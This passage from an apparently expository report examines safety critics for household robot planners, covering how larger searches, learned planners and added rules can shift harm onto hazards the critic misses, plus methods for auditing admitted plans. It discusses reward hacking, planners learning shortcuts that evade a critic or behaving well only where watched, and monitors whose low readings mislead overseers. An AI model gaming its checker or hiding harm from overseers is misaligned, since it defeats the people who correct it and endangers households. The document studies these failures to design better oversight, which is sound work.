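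The type of mistake shifted in a way that the average doesn't show. As the number of candidates grew, the checker more often predicted that a movement was safe when it went on to break a rule. These misses rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. The counts cover 40 of the 60 cases. Total violations didn't rise, so the search probably avoided more of the dangers that the checker could predict but ran into more of those it couldn't. This resembles moving harm to unflagged hazards, but the misses came from artificial errors in a simulator, not from kinds of hazard that a language model fails to recognise.

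In the main runs, the arm weighed safety against progress. Khattar and colleagues also replayed saved decisions under a rule like the one Wachi and colleagues studied. This rule discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe and took the remaining one with the most progress. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. However, with five candidates, no movement passed at 268 decisions, and the count leaves those out. With 75, at least one always passed. If a quarter of those 268 decisions ended in an unsafe choice with 75 candidates, they would account for the whole rise, so this comparison is weaker evidence of amplification than it first appears.

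Results varied widely between tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, when the checker's arm responded too strongly, the share of runs that finished safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results. A longer series of runs showed a similar decline.

Search helps when the checker is accurate. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, used an exact copy of the simulator to check a robot's next movement. If the movement was unsafe, the filter simulated 15 alternatives and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all of them were unsafe, it could also lift the arm out of the way. On two standard sets of tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

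Learned critics did not choose nearly as well. Bolla measured how often a critic ranked a dangerous example above a safe one, where guessing would score 0.5. Critics that saw the proposed movement scored up to 0.864 across different situations, but only about 0.55 to 0.56 when ranking movements in the same situation. A critic that saw the situation but not the movement also scored 0.864 on the first test. The high score therefore mostly measures whether critics can recognise a risky situation, and is little evidence that they can choose a safe movement in it. A household critic that flags every plan involving a power strip, whatever the robot does with it, has a similar problem. More training examples with both safe and unsafe options might improve the ranking, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both.

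Wachi and colleagues assume that every candidate is drawn independently. They suspect that a planner that adjusts its search based on earlier scores could amplify a filter's errors more, but they don't test this. Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested such a planner in *Goodhart in the Planner*, though without a safety filter. The planner generated 256 variations on its current plan, scored them with a model trained on human preferences, took a weighted average of them, and carried out the first step of that average before planning again. A harder search put more of the weight on the top-scoring variations.

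When the task was to open a drawer, the simple policy that supplied the robot's starting plans succeeded in all ten runs. Harder search using a score trained on human judgements failed in all 20. Across the study, harder search cut true performance by up to 76%, although the scores still agreed with 75 to 97% of the human or simulated judgements that the researchers had held back for testing. When the score was perfectly accurate, search usually helped. The failures were mostly unfinished tasks, not injuries, but they show that constant replanning doesn't protect a robot from a misleading score.

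None of these experiments tests a language-model critic on whole household plans while varying the number of candidates. They do suggest that search makes the robot safer or better at its task when the score or checker is accurate about the top candidates, but that more search can erase or reverse this benefit when the score or checker is wrong about them.

### Limiting the search

Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how far the final choice can depart from a random pick among the admitted candidates. They measure the departure with a number C. For each candidate the system might choose, take how many times likelier the selection rule makes it than a random pick would, and average this over the system's choices. A random pick has a C of 1. A rule that picks at random from the top-scoring quarter has a C of 4. If κ is the contamination, then

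|P(unsafe choice) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

This formula doesn't include N, so as long as C stays fixed, even an unlimited search can't make unsafe choices certain when contamination is low. The limit is often loose. With contamination of 2.5% and a C of 4, it allows up to about 30% of choices to be unsafe. The rule that picks from the top quarter makes no candidate more than four times as likely to be chosen, so multiplying 2.5% by four gives a tighter limit of 10%.

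Their own selection rule caps the scores, gives higher-scoring candidates more weight without letting a few dominate, and then picks one at random by weight. In the toy problem, it made unsafe choices 1.5% to 2.4% of the time at every search size, with an average quality of about 0.79. When the researchers weakened the restriction, the unsafe rate rose to about 15% at the largest search size.

Restricting the choice can't remove contamination. Even a C of 1 leaves the unsafe rate at κ, because the selection rule can't distinguish a missed hazard from any other admitted plan. A restriction protects against a bad score, but it can also keep a good score from helping. With Skywork, taking the top scorer led to unsafe choices in 6.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% under the restricted rule.

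Khattar and colleagues tried a similar compromise on the simulated arm, choosing plans at random with a preference for higher scores. At the best setting for each type of checker error, violations fell by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points compared with always taking the top-scoring plan. These figures are probably optimistic, because no single setting was best for every type of error and someone installing a robot wouldn't know in advance which error its checker makes.

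These limits raise the broader question of when optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, backfires. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a gap between the proxy and the real goal is unavoidable, that strong optimisation plausibly makes the two conflict, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point this will happen. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation as a matter of principle. It is a position paper that relies on other people's theorems. The Skywork result shows that longer searches can help across the whole range tested, but it doesn't guarantee that even longer ones would.

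Bakshi and Bose explain why choosing the highest-scoring of N plans can guarantee less and less as N grows, even though the winner's apparent lead keeps growing. That lead grows slowly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 plans scores no more than about 3.3 standard deviations above the average. But in the worst case, the scoring error can be concentrated entirely on that plan, where it could reach about 16 times its usual spread. If the errors are spread more widely than the scores themselves, no amount of search can guarantee an improvement.

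A builder can estimate that spread by measuring errors on the planner's own proposals. Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs of plans to set the search strength, and the robot kept 86 to 94% of its starting policy's performance on two tasks. So some measurements can locate a safe limit, contrary to the strongest reading of Maier and colleagues' argument. But the method can't detect a mistake that the score shares with whoever ranks the plans. For example, if neither the score nor the person ranking lunches accounts for the dirty knife, the contaminated salad will still be rated as a good plan.

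Changing the score may be easier than limiting the search. A builder could reward the robot for having lunch ready by noon instead of as early as possible, and choose at random among the admitted plans that meet the deadline. The robot would then gain nothing by skipping the knife wash unless time was short.

In some cases the robot may not need to compare its own alternatives. Bolla tried a simpler rule in which the robot carried out its first proposal unless the simulator predicted a violation, and otherwise considered only two fixed motions that lifted the arm away. This rule came within 0.8 percentage points of the full search's safety on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on a second, where it also completed somewhat fewer tasks. It still needed an exact simulator to detect the danger, and lifting the arm won't prevent many of the dangers in a kitchen.

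## What changes when the planner or the critic learns

If a planner learns from experience, the critic affects which plans it proposes as well as which ones it may carry out. The planner may become safer, or it may only get better at avoiding rejection. Critics also change, usually because somebody adds a rule after an accident. Each new rule blocks some plans, and the planner has to find others.

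### Training behind a perfect filter

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour those that earn the most. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a reassuring result about such learning behind a safety filter. Their filter carries out a safe action in place of an unsafe one, rather than sending the unsafe one back to the planner.

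The proof starts with a set of failures that must never happen, such as a car hitting a wall. A car going too fast to brake in time hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. Oh and colleagues count a situation as safe only if some course of action would avoid failure forever. A perfect filter replaces every action that could lead out of the safe situations and leaves all other actions alone. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that training starts in a safe situation, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter stay the same.

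Under these assumptions, training never causes a failure, whatever the learning method. Methods that would settle on a good strategy without the filter still do so with it. With the filter left on, the best strategy gets as much reward as the best strategy that is always safe, because the filter makes every action safe and never alters a safe one. Blocking one failure can't push the robot towards another on the list, because the filter blocks them all.

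In tests of the idea, a simulated car had to race around a circle without touching the surrounding walls, or reach a goal without hitting pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop safely, and allowed the action only if the attempt succeeded. It prevented every violation in five training runs on each task. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which situations were safe. It let some violations through, but fewer than with two training methods that used no filter. With either filter, the trained car performed at least as well as it did with those methods.

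An imperfect filter can therefore still help. But walls and pillars were the only hazards in these tests, and the filters' designers knew about both, so the car had no way to cause harm that they hadn't listed.

### Training behind a filter that makes mistakes

A household critic breaks the theorem's main assumption in two ways. It blocks some safe plans, perhaps including the best one for the job, and admits some dangerous ones. If a dangerous plan gets through and earns a reward, training reinforces it like any other. The planner then learns whichever admitted behaviour earns the most reward, whether or not it is safe.

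In an invented example, a robot's planner can choose from three ways to make lunch. The fastest has a recognised hazard and earns 10 points, while a safe method earns 8. The third has an unrecognised hazard. The critic blocks the recognised hazard 90% of the time and never flags the other two methods. When it blocks a plan, the robot uses the safe method instead and earns 8 points. The table shows which method the planner would settle on after enough training, depending on how many points the third method earns.

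| Training condition | Unrecognised hazard earns 9 | Unrecognised hazard earns 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Recognised hazard at every lunch | Recognised hazard at every lunch |
| Critic | Unrecognised hazard at every lunch | Recognised hazard at one lunch in ten |
| Critic, with half a point lost per rejection | Unrecognised hazard at every lunch | Safe lunches |
| Perfect filter | Safe lunches | Safe lunches |

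In the right-hand column, the planner keeps proposing the fastest method because that method earns 10 points when the critic misses it and 8 otherwise, an average of 8.2. A small penalty for rejections lowers the average to 7.75, so the planner switches to the safe method. Training planners to avoid rejections, as Kim and colleagues recommend, would help in a case like this.

In the left-hand column, the penalty changes nothing, because the planner already has a method that the critic never rejects. The critic replaces every harmful lunch with one that is harmful in a different way, so the relocation ratio is one to one. Catching more of the recognised hazards wouldn't help. The developers would have to make the critic detect the other hazard, or stop rewarding whatever makes that hazard attractive.

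A large search at the time of use can have the same effect, as the previous section showed. But a trained planner may propose the missed hazard first, and then limiting the number of candidates would no longer protect the household.

Real training may not produce this result. A language model starts with ordinary human ways of making lunch and may never try the dangerous shortcut, or the shortcut may not increase its reward. But developers can't tell which has happened just by watching the number of alarms fall. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) finds that a monitor's low reading does not show that the behaviour has stopped.

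### Neglecting what nobody scores

A planner might also cause more unrecognised harm without gaining from it, by giving less attention to hazards that don't affect its score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) bases its model of this on the economic result that people shift their effort towards the parts of a job that are easy to measure.

In the model, the quality of an AI's work has many dimensions, and its developers score only some of them. The AI divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if each dimension had one of these weights:

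- Scored dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unscored dimension: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the dimension matters to people and r is how much the score rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the AI's behaviour follows the score instead of what people want. Wang and Huang prove that an unscored dimension never gets more effort than it ideally should, and that it gets less whenever its actual and ideal effort are both above zero.

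This result predicts neglect, but it doesn't show that a critic makes neglect worse, because it compares the planner with an ideal one. A planner without a critic might neglect the same hazards. To see whether the model predicts relocation, we need to compare the same planner before and after a critic adds to its score. The theorem doesn't make this comparison, but we can make it with the formulas.

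Suppose a planner divides its effort between finishing the task, preventing fires and keeping food clean. All three matter equally, and the score weights those it covers equally. Half of the planner's behaviour follows the score (λ = 0.5), and quality grows with the square root of effort. At first the score covers only the task, and then a critic adds fire safety.

| Share of effort | Ideal | Only the task scored | Fire critic added |
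|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Preventing fires | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| Keeping food clean | 33% | 17% | 11% |

With the critic, the planner puts less effort into food hygiene as well as into the task. So the model does predict relocation of harm when we compare the planner with and without the critic. In this example, fire safety improves about three and a half times as much as food hygiene worsens, and the total quality of the robot's work rises slightly, so the critic would still be worth having.

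The loss occurs because the planner has a fixed amount of effort. With 50% more effort, it would restore food hygiene to its earlier level. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that work on a scored dimension can improve an unscored one. A planner that checks the counter for fire risks might also detect the raw chicken there, in which case a fire critic could reduce contamination.

The model cannot represent a planner that gains points by doing something dangerous, as happened in the lunch example. If planners merely neglect unscored hazards, harm should rise moderately across many of them when a new critic is introduced, but if planners learn shortcuts that earn points, harm should rise sharply in the few unrecognised hazards where the dangerous action saves time or effort. Giving the planner more time could help with the first pattern, but it would do little about the second unless the reward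 also changed.

### Moral judgement in text games

Researchers were training agents with a language model's moral judgement several years before the current household critics. They used text adventures, in which a player reads a description and chooses or types an action. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues annotated 25 such games from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking every passage where an action had moral significance and rating its severity from one to three.

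The games' scores were a poor guide to good behaviour: when human experts played for the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Hendrycks and colleagues combined an agent's learned estimate of each action's value with the output of a language model trained on a separate collection of moral judgements. This reduced immoral behaviour throughout training without making the agents worse at the games.

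The annotations were used only for evaluation, so harm was measured independently of the conscience. They covered everything a game could do, which would be impossible for a real home. They were still imperfect. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), crowd workers who saw the annotated situations in context considered only 81% of them morally significant. The original study's main measure also added up the severity of all harm to others, so a fall in the total could hide a rise in one kind of harm.

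A later benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023), has 134 text games and labels violations by kind, such as stealing, spying and deception. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several agents on ten of the games. The table gives violations relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100. The first two agents were trained by reinforcement learning, one for points alone and one with a conscience that penalised actions it classified as harmful. The last two are a small language model, Llama 2 7B, with and without an instruction to behave ethically.

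| Kind of violation | Trained for points | Trained with a conscience | Language model | Language model told to be ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trespassing | 197 | 102 | 111 | 104 |
| Non-physical harm | 185 | 124 | 101 | 89 |
| Physical harm | 180 | 113 | 101 | 95 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 121 | 111 | 100 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 114 | 107 | 90 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 105 | 100 | 99 |
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 81 | 77 |
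| Deception | 142 | 98 | 107 | 108 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 91 | 80 |
| Spying | 130 | 111 | 105 | 112 |

Training with a conscience reduced every kind of violation, by amounts ranging from 15% for spying to 48% for trespassing. The agent also sought less power and did less damage to other characters' well-being, while its points fell only from 29.7 to 27.7. These results count against the idea that a learning agent must replace one prohibited harm with another.

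However, the conscience scored actions for immorality, power-seeking and damage to well-being, the same three categories the benchmark uses to measure harm, so none of the harms in the table was clearly outside what the conscience was supposed to detect. A better test of whether harm moves would be to train an agent with a conscience that does not flag spying, for example, and see whether it spies more than an agent with no conscience.

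After the ethical instruction, the language model spied more, deception hardly changed, and the other eight kinds of violation became less common. This is weak evidence that the instruction shifted harm towards spying. An instruction doesn't block any actions, and the model scored only slightly better than random play, so it showed little goal-directed behavior for the instruction to divert. The increase in spying may also be due to chance, since the results give no margin of error for it.

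Mujtaba and colleagues' own method comes closer to the missing test. They took the agents trained for points and steered them away from one kind of violation at a time, without further training. When the steering and the original training had equal weight, total violations averaged 100 across these agents, compared with 162 for the unsteered agent, so avoiding one kind of violation didn't raise the total. But the steered agents earned only about half as many points, and an agent that has largely stopped pursuing points has less need to replace one kind of violation with another. One kind of violation could also have increased even though the total fell.

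More recent work on these games has tried to control the overall rate of violations. In one game, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) produced violation rates of 6.1%, 8.2% and 12.0% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%. It identifies violations by asking another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13 categories and adding up the answers, which makes it easier to apply to games that nobody has annotated. But the total can't show whether violations moved between categories, and the check itself relies on a language model.

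### Adding a rule after each failure

Developers who learn that their critic missed a hazard will usually add a rule against it, but it is hard to decide how general the rule should be. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its developers forbid it to break white vases, it may break a blue one next. They could keep adding rules for other colours, or they could have the robot treat the rules as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all.

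People make this kind of inference easily, and language models often can too. A critic with a rule against metal spoons in the microwave may well reject foil. But examples can support more than one lesson. A robot that gets a new rule whenever somebody sees a breakage might learn to avoid breaking things, or only to avoid breaking them where people can see. Rules about vases also do little to prevent food poisoning. The rules in SafeMindAgent, for instance, gave much less protection when they came from a different type of task.

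The computer program Eurisko is a real example of a planner getting around successive rules. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, used it to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each fleet to hold back a certain tonnage of ships as fuel tenders, and Eurisko suggested using warships for this. A damaged ship in the front line could then trade places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules permitted this, but players had hardly ever done it.

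The tournament's directors considered the design too powerful and slowed down the exchange of ships from 1982. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

This is Lenat's own account of his program, and the game suited Eurisko unusually well because it had exact rules and a clear measure of success. Eurisko was also built to search for unusual designs, and a language model making lunch may not search nearly as hard. Still, the episode shows that a reasonable rule change can open up strategies that the rule-makers didn't foresee, even in a game they designed.

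### Rules that come from near misses and failed runs

A critic can learn without an accident. When SafeGate defers because its library doesn't cover a danger, it also asks the user to create a new template. A template lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that should stop the robot at once. Answering a question about the scene isn't enough, because SafeGate would still have no conditions to enforce.

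Obi and colleagues designed SafeGate to prompt users for new templates because they accept that no library can anticipate every household hazard. The library can then grow before anyone gets hurt, which is better than waiting for accidents. SafeGate did prompt users in trials with a physical robot, but the paper gives no figures for how well the new templates worked. Because SafeGate defers only when its language model detects the danger, the hazards most likely to receive a new template are ones the critic already partly recognises.

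*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates rule writing. A language model compares failed and successful runs of a task and fills in one of six types of rule, such as "do this before that". Ordinary software turns the rule into a check on the agent's actions and tests it on recorded runs. The system accepts the rule only if the check would have intervened in at least 30% of the failures without blocking too many useful actions.

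In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, an agent can ruin a task by selecting the object it wants to test before selecting the thermometer. Without enforcement, agents broke rules against such mistakes in 70% of runs. Telling them the correct rule made no difference, but enforcing it reduced the violation rate to 0%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, enforcement reduced the rate from 40% to 1%.

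These falls are weak evidence, because the software that enforced the rules also counted the violations. Task scores are better evidence because they came from the simulations themselves, and they rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop. The rules concerned wasted or irreversible steps in text-based tasks, so the results don't directly measure injuries. They do show that an agent can break a rule it has been given, which supports enforcing important rules instead of only stating them.

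Many of the proposed rules failed, and 71% of those rejected across five rounds of rule-writing wouldn't have blocked any action in the failures that prompted them. The researchers added a sixth type of rule because many rejected rules described a problem that the original five types couldn't express. The new type corrected some individual failures but didn't increase the number of tasks with an accepted rule. In these cases, the hard part was turning an explanation of what went wrong into a rule that would have prevented it.

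Rules based only on failures can also be far too broad. In an early WebShop experiment, the language model saw only failed runs and wrote a rule that wrongly interfered with 61.4% of the successful ones. The same risk applies to household critics, because an accident report describes the meal that caused a fire but not the hundreds of similar meals that didn't.

Rules that are acceptable individually can obstruct an agent when combined. As Zhao and colleagues combined more accepted rules, up to about 33, the share of actions blocked rose from 35% to 45%, and to 51% when the rules covered overlapping situations. In a household, more blocked actions would mean more replacement plans, some of which may carry hazards that no rule covers.

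### Whether the list of hazards ever closes

A list of rules could become nearly complete if a few kinds of hazard caused almost all accidents, but this would take much longer if there were many rare kinds. Suppose 20 common hazards account for 80% of a planner's dangerous plans and 1,000 rare ones account for the rest, with the hazards in each group equally frequent. Suppose also that each kind causes one accident when it first appears, and a new rule then blocks it completely.

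| Dangerous plans proposed so far | Kinds that have caused an accident | Share of new dangerous plans that would get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 39 | 21% |
| 1,000 | About 201 | 16% |
| 10,000 | About 885 | 2.7% |

The early rules help a lot because they soon cover nearly all of the common hazards. After that, learning from another 900 dangerous plans reduces the share that gets through by only about five percentage points. A company with many robots could learn faster by sharing rules between them, but each rule would still come after an accident.

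The calculation also optimistically assumes that every rule works perfectly and that the planner never replaces a blocked plan with a different dangerous one. It leaves out hazards that arise when people buy new appliances or the robot gains new skills.

Wang and Huang argue that checking falls further behind as an AI gains tools, because developers have to consider combinations as well as individual tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. If a constant fraction of pairs creates a new aspect of quality to check, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these aspects that developers can check approaches zero. Household objects also combine in this way, as with the blender in the sink.

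But this argument holds only if each new aspect needs its own share of the evaluation budget, and one well-chosen rule can cover many combinations. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, write rules about classes of objects. One rule applies whenever anything flammable is next to a heat source, so a new candle needs no new rule if the system labels it correctly. Their household agent also learns from its own runs how to deal with a hazard and still finish the task.

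This agent learns better responses to known hazards. Its hazard rules come from a finite set of safety principles, written in a fixed vocabulary before the robot starts work. It also uses these rules to judge whether a run went well, so if a meal makes somebody ill in a way no rule describes, the agent may record the run as a success.

Broad classes can therefore make the list much shorter, but they don't complete it. Developers could look for missing classes before their own robots cause accidents, either by checking hospital injury reports or by having people inspect a sample of the plans the critic approved.

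### Listing what the robot may do

The alternative is to list permitted actions and refuse everything else, as Yudkowsky recommended. An oversight then usually prevents a useful task instead of causing an injury. If the household buys an unfamiliar appliance, a critic that checks a list of hazards may let the robot use it, whereas a robot limited to permitted actions would have to ask.

Permission has to specify the circumstances as well as the type of action. An entry for wiping the sink would have to specify a sink that contains nothing electrical, and perhaps no knives or glass. If the entry leaves out a condition, it permits the robot to do something dangerous, but if it includes too many, the robot will refuse to clean a safe sink.

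There is little direct evidence on how much such a list would reduce usefulness. The closest comparison is Zhao and colleagues' test of OntoGuard, an earlier system that checks proposed actions against formal descriptions derived from demonstrations. These descriptions are similar, but not identical, to a list of permitted actions. The table compares OntoGuard's success rate with that of ReAct, an ordinary agent using the same language model.

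| Test | Ordinary agent | OntoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 85.1% | 29.9% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| TextCraft (crafting objects) | 66.7% | 78.3% |

Most owners would not accept the loss on household tasks. But the improvement on TextCraft shows that restricting actions can also keep an agent from wasting time on steps that don't work. OntoGuard competed with the researchers' own system, and its creators might have configured it better. The comparison also didn't measure physical harm, so it can't show whether the loss on household tasks came with any gain in safety.

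In some settings, a test can replace a written list. Oh and colleagues' first filter allowed the simulated car to take an action only if it could safely stop afterwards. The car still performed at least as well as it did without a filter. This worked because stopping was always safe and the simulator could predict whether the car would be able to stop. Neither condition is guaranteed for a kitchen robot carrying a hot pan.

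A household could also build a list gradually, with a person approving each new entry. The list's quality would then depend on how carefully people read the requests. Reviewers in the Anthropic test described earlier caught fewer dangers as the requests piled up, so an owner whose robot asked about every household object would soon approve everything.

It would make more sense to require permission only for objects with which a mistake could cause serious injury, such as stoves, blades, medicines and cleaning chemicals, and to leave the rest to a critic. The robot would ask fewer questions, and people would be more likely to read them. Someone would still have to know which objects are dangerous, but an owner can list the chemicals under the sink much more easily than all the ways a robot might misuse them.

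## Estimating the harm in plans the critic admitted

When a critic blocks a plan, the robot's owner may complain, and the company behind the robot can review the decision. When the critic admits a plan, nobody has a reason to review it unless something visibly goes wrong. The company therefore collects good records of the plans the critic blocks but poor records of the harmful plans it admits.

In the household with 1,000 plans, the critic blocks 185 of the 250 harmful plans, a detection rate of 74%. Suppose reviewers confirm all 185, but the household notices only 10 of the 65 harmful plans that got through. The records then contain 195 harmful plans, and the critic appears to have caught 95% of them. If the critic caught only half of the harmful plans and the household noticed the same fraction of misses, the apparent detection rate would still be 87%.

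Reviewing blocked plans finds false alarms, which make up 75 of the 260 blocks in this household. To find misses, people have to review the admitted plans. *Catching One in Five* (2026) shows how much human review can find. It describes a commercial software agent that handles transactions in conversation, with a language model judging its work. The judge caught 22% of the recurring defects that human reviewers confirmed in one batch and almost none in the next. Some later defects were old ones that had returned after a fix, and the judge missed them again. These defects were not physical injuries, and they were counted differently in each batch, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a household critic might miss.

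### Checking admitted plans in a simulator

A simulator can check every plan the critic admits. DESPITE, the benchmark in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, has 12,279 tasks for this kind of checking. Each task specifies the objects, their starting arrangement, the goal and the robot's available actions. It also contains a danger condition, a formal rule for when an action causes harm. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table triggers the condition, but putting it in a drawer doesn't.

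The planner's input includes the fact that a child is near the table, but not the danger condition. Ordinary software then works through the plan step by step, checking whether it reaches the goal and whether it triggers a danger. The same plan always gets the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when a language model is the judge.

The researchers ran their 23 models on 1,044 tasks that had proved difficult for an earlier group of seven models. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview is the planner mentioned earlier that nearly always produced a working plan, but often a dangerous one. For each of the five most capable planners, the table gives the percentage of tasks on which its plan worked but was dangerous, calculated from the published rates.

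| Planner | All tasks | Physical dangers | Breaches of privacy or social norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 18 | 13 | 36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26 | 24 | 33 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 28 | 27 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 43 | 38 | 59 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 48 | 46 | 55 |

All five did worse on breaches of privacy or social norms, such as interrupting a church service to make a delivery. The researchers point out that a sensor can detect a spill or a collision, but a robot has to infer whether someone has consented or whether this is a bad moment. A critic would have to make the same inference, so it may well miss many of the same breaches.

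DESPITE also shows why a builder who upgrades a planner needs to measure residual harm again, even if the critic hasn't changed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produced a dangerous plan on 32% of the tasks without extended reasoning and on 43% with it. With extended reasoning, the model was somewhat better at avoiding danger but much better at planning, so far more of its plans worked, including the dangerous ones.

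The researchers tested planners without a critic, but the same software could check the plans that a critic admits. On 1,000 tasks like these, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview would produce about 283 dangerous plans and 713 safe ones. A critic that blocked 90% of the dangerous plans and 10% of the safe ones would admit about 670 plans, of which 28, or 4.2%, would be dangerous. The software would count every admitted plan that triggered a danger condition, whether or not a person would have noticed the danger.

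The 4.2% wouldn't apply to a real home. Every DESPITE task contains a danger, and these were the hard ones, so everyday chores should go better. But the task descriptions are unusually tidy. Adding irrelevant actions to 50 tasks lowered the rate at which seven models avoided danger by an average of 10.9 percentage points.

Like the other tests, DESPITE can detect only the dangers written into it. A language model wrote them, drawing on collections of household tasks, a database of social norms and American hospital injury reports. Automatic checks removed 46% of the drafts, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. This probably removed most of the implausible dangers, but it couldn't make the list complete. In the knife task, for example, putting the knife in a drawer counts as safe, although a real child might open the drawer. If a critic blocked some plans and the planner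 responded by leaving more knives in unlocked drawers, the simulator would record only an improvement.

### Auditing a random sample

People can find harms that nobody wrote into a simulator. They can't examine every plan, but a random sample is enough to estimate how common the harm is. If a share p of admitted plans is harmful, the probability that n randomly chosen plans include no harmful ones is

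(1 − p)^n

If 1% of admitted plans were harmful, an audit of 300 chosen at random would find no harm about 5% of the time. An audit that finds none therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the harmful share. When an audit of another size finds no harm, dividing three by the number of plans gives nearly the same bound as the exact formula.

Even within a 1% bound, a robot that carries out 20 plans a day could carry out 73 harmful plans a year. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, auditors would need to examine about 30,000 plans and find no harm in any of them. Random audits therefore work well for measuring common harms, such as poor food hygiene, but they are too slow to rule out a rare fatal accident.

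An audit that finds harm can correct the detection rate. If auditors examined 300 of the household's 740 admitted plans and found 26 harmful ones, they would estimate about 64 harmful plans among all 740. The critic blocked 185 harmful plans, so its estimated detection rate would be 74%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, rather than the 95% suggested by the household's own records.

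The sample has to include plans that look harmless. Auditors who examined only plans with knives or stoves would never find a hazard in a plan to put away the shopping. They can examine risky-looking plans more often, provided they correct for it. If they examine one in five plans that use the stove and one in 50 of the others, they count each harmful stove plan they find as five and each other harmful plan as 50.

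Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the harmful plans, a clean audit of 300 gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%. They will flag some harmless plans too. Suppose they flag a share a of harmful plans and a share b of harmless ones. If r is the share of all audited plans that they flag, the true harmful share is

(r − b) / (a − b)

People judged about 86% of the EMBGuard photographs correctly, so suppose household auditors flag 85% of harmful plans and 15% of harmless ones. If 8.8% of the admitted plans are harmful, the auditors will flag about 21% of them, and nearly two-thirds of those flags will be wrong. The formula recovers the 8.8%, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumed flag rates, a and b. If the auditors actually flag only 12% of harmless plans, but the calculation still uses 15%, the estimate falls to 4.9%. A second, more careful review of the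 flagged plans would make the estimate much more reliable.

Auditors could measure their own error rates by mixing in plans whose dangers are known. But these test plans can contain only hazards that somebody has thought of, and auditors probably recognise those more easily than other hazards. The value of *a* would then be too high and the estimate of harm too low.

A language model could extend the audit by judging many more plans than people have time to judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares ways of estimating a failure rate from human labels and an automatic judge's labels. The crudest method assumes the judge is always right. Using human labels alone avoids the judge's errors, but people must then label many examples to get a precise estimate. Combining the two can help, as long as people label a random sample of the plans the judge considers safe,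 because the judge's misses would otherwise stay hidden, as the critic's did.

Auditors should also have more information than the critic had. A plan to wipe the counter reads the same whether or not the stove beside it is lit, so auditors who see only the written plan will miss the danger too. Video would help, as would checking later whether the food made anyone ill.

### Comparing two critics

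Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two critics that review the same plans. The second critic only has to record its verdicts, not block plans.

Suppose the first critic detects 40 harmful plans and the second detects 30, with 24 in common. The second critic has found 24 of the first critic's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all harmful plans, its 30 detections imply a total of 50:

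40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the critics found 46 different plans, which leaves an estimated four that neither detected. This method takes less work than a random audit because people only have to check the plans that at least one critic flagged. That check is necessary because false alarms distort the estimate. Adding five false alarms to each critic's total, with none shared, would raise the estimate from 50 to about 66.

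The calculation assumes that a plan missed by one critic is no harder than average for the other to detect. If the household also had 50 plans with contaminated food, and neither critic could recognise contamination, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 24. The estimate would still be four unseen harmful plans, although the true number would be 54.

Partial blind spots can also cause this error. Suppose there are 100 harmful plans, and each critic detects 80% of an easy half and 20% of a difficult half. Each would find 50, with about 34 in common, and the estimate would be 74. Since language models tend to share errors, an estimate from two of them is best treated as a minimum. However, the estimate can be too high if the critics specialise. If one detects mainly fires and the other mainly contamination, they will have few detections in common, which raises the estimate.

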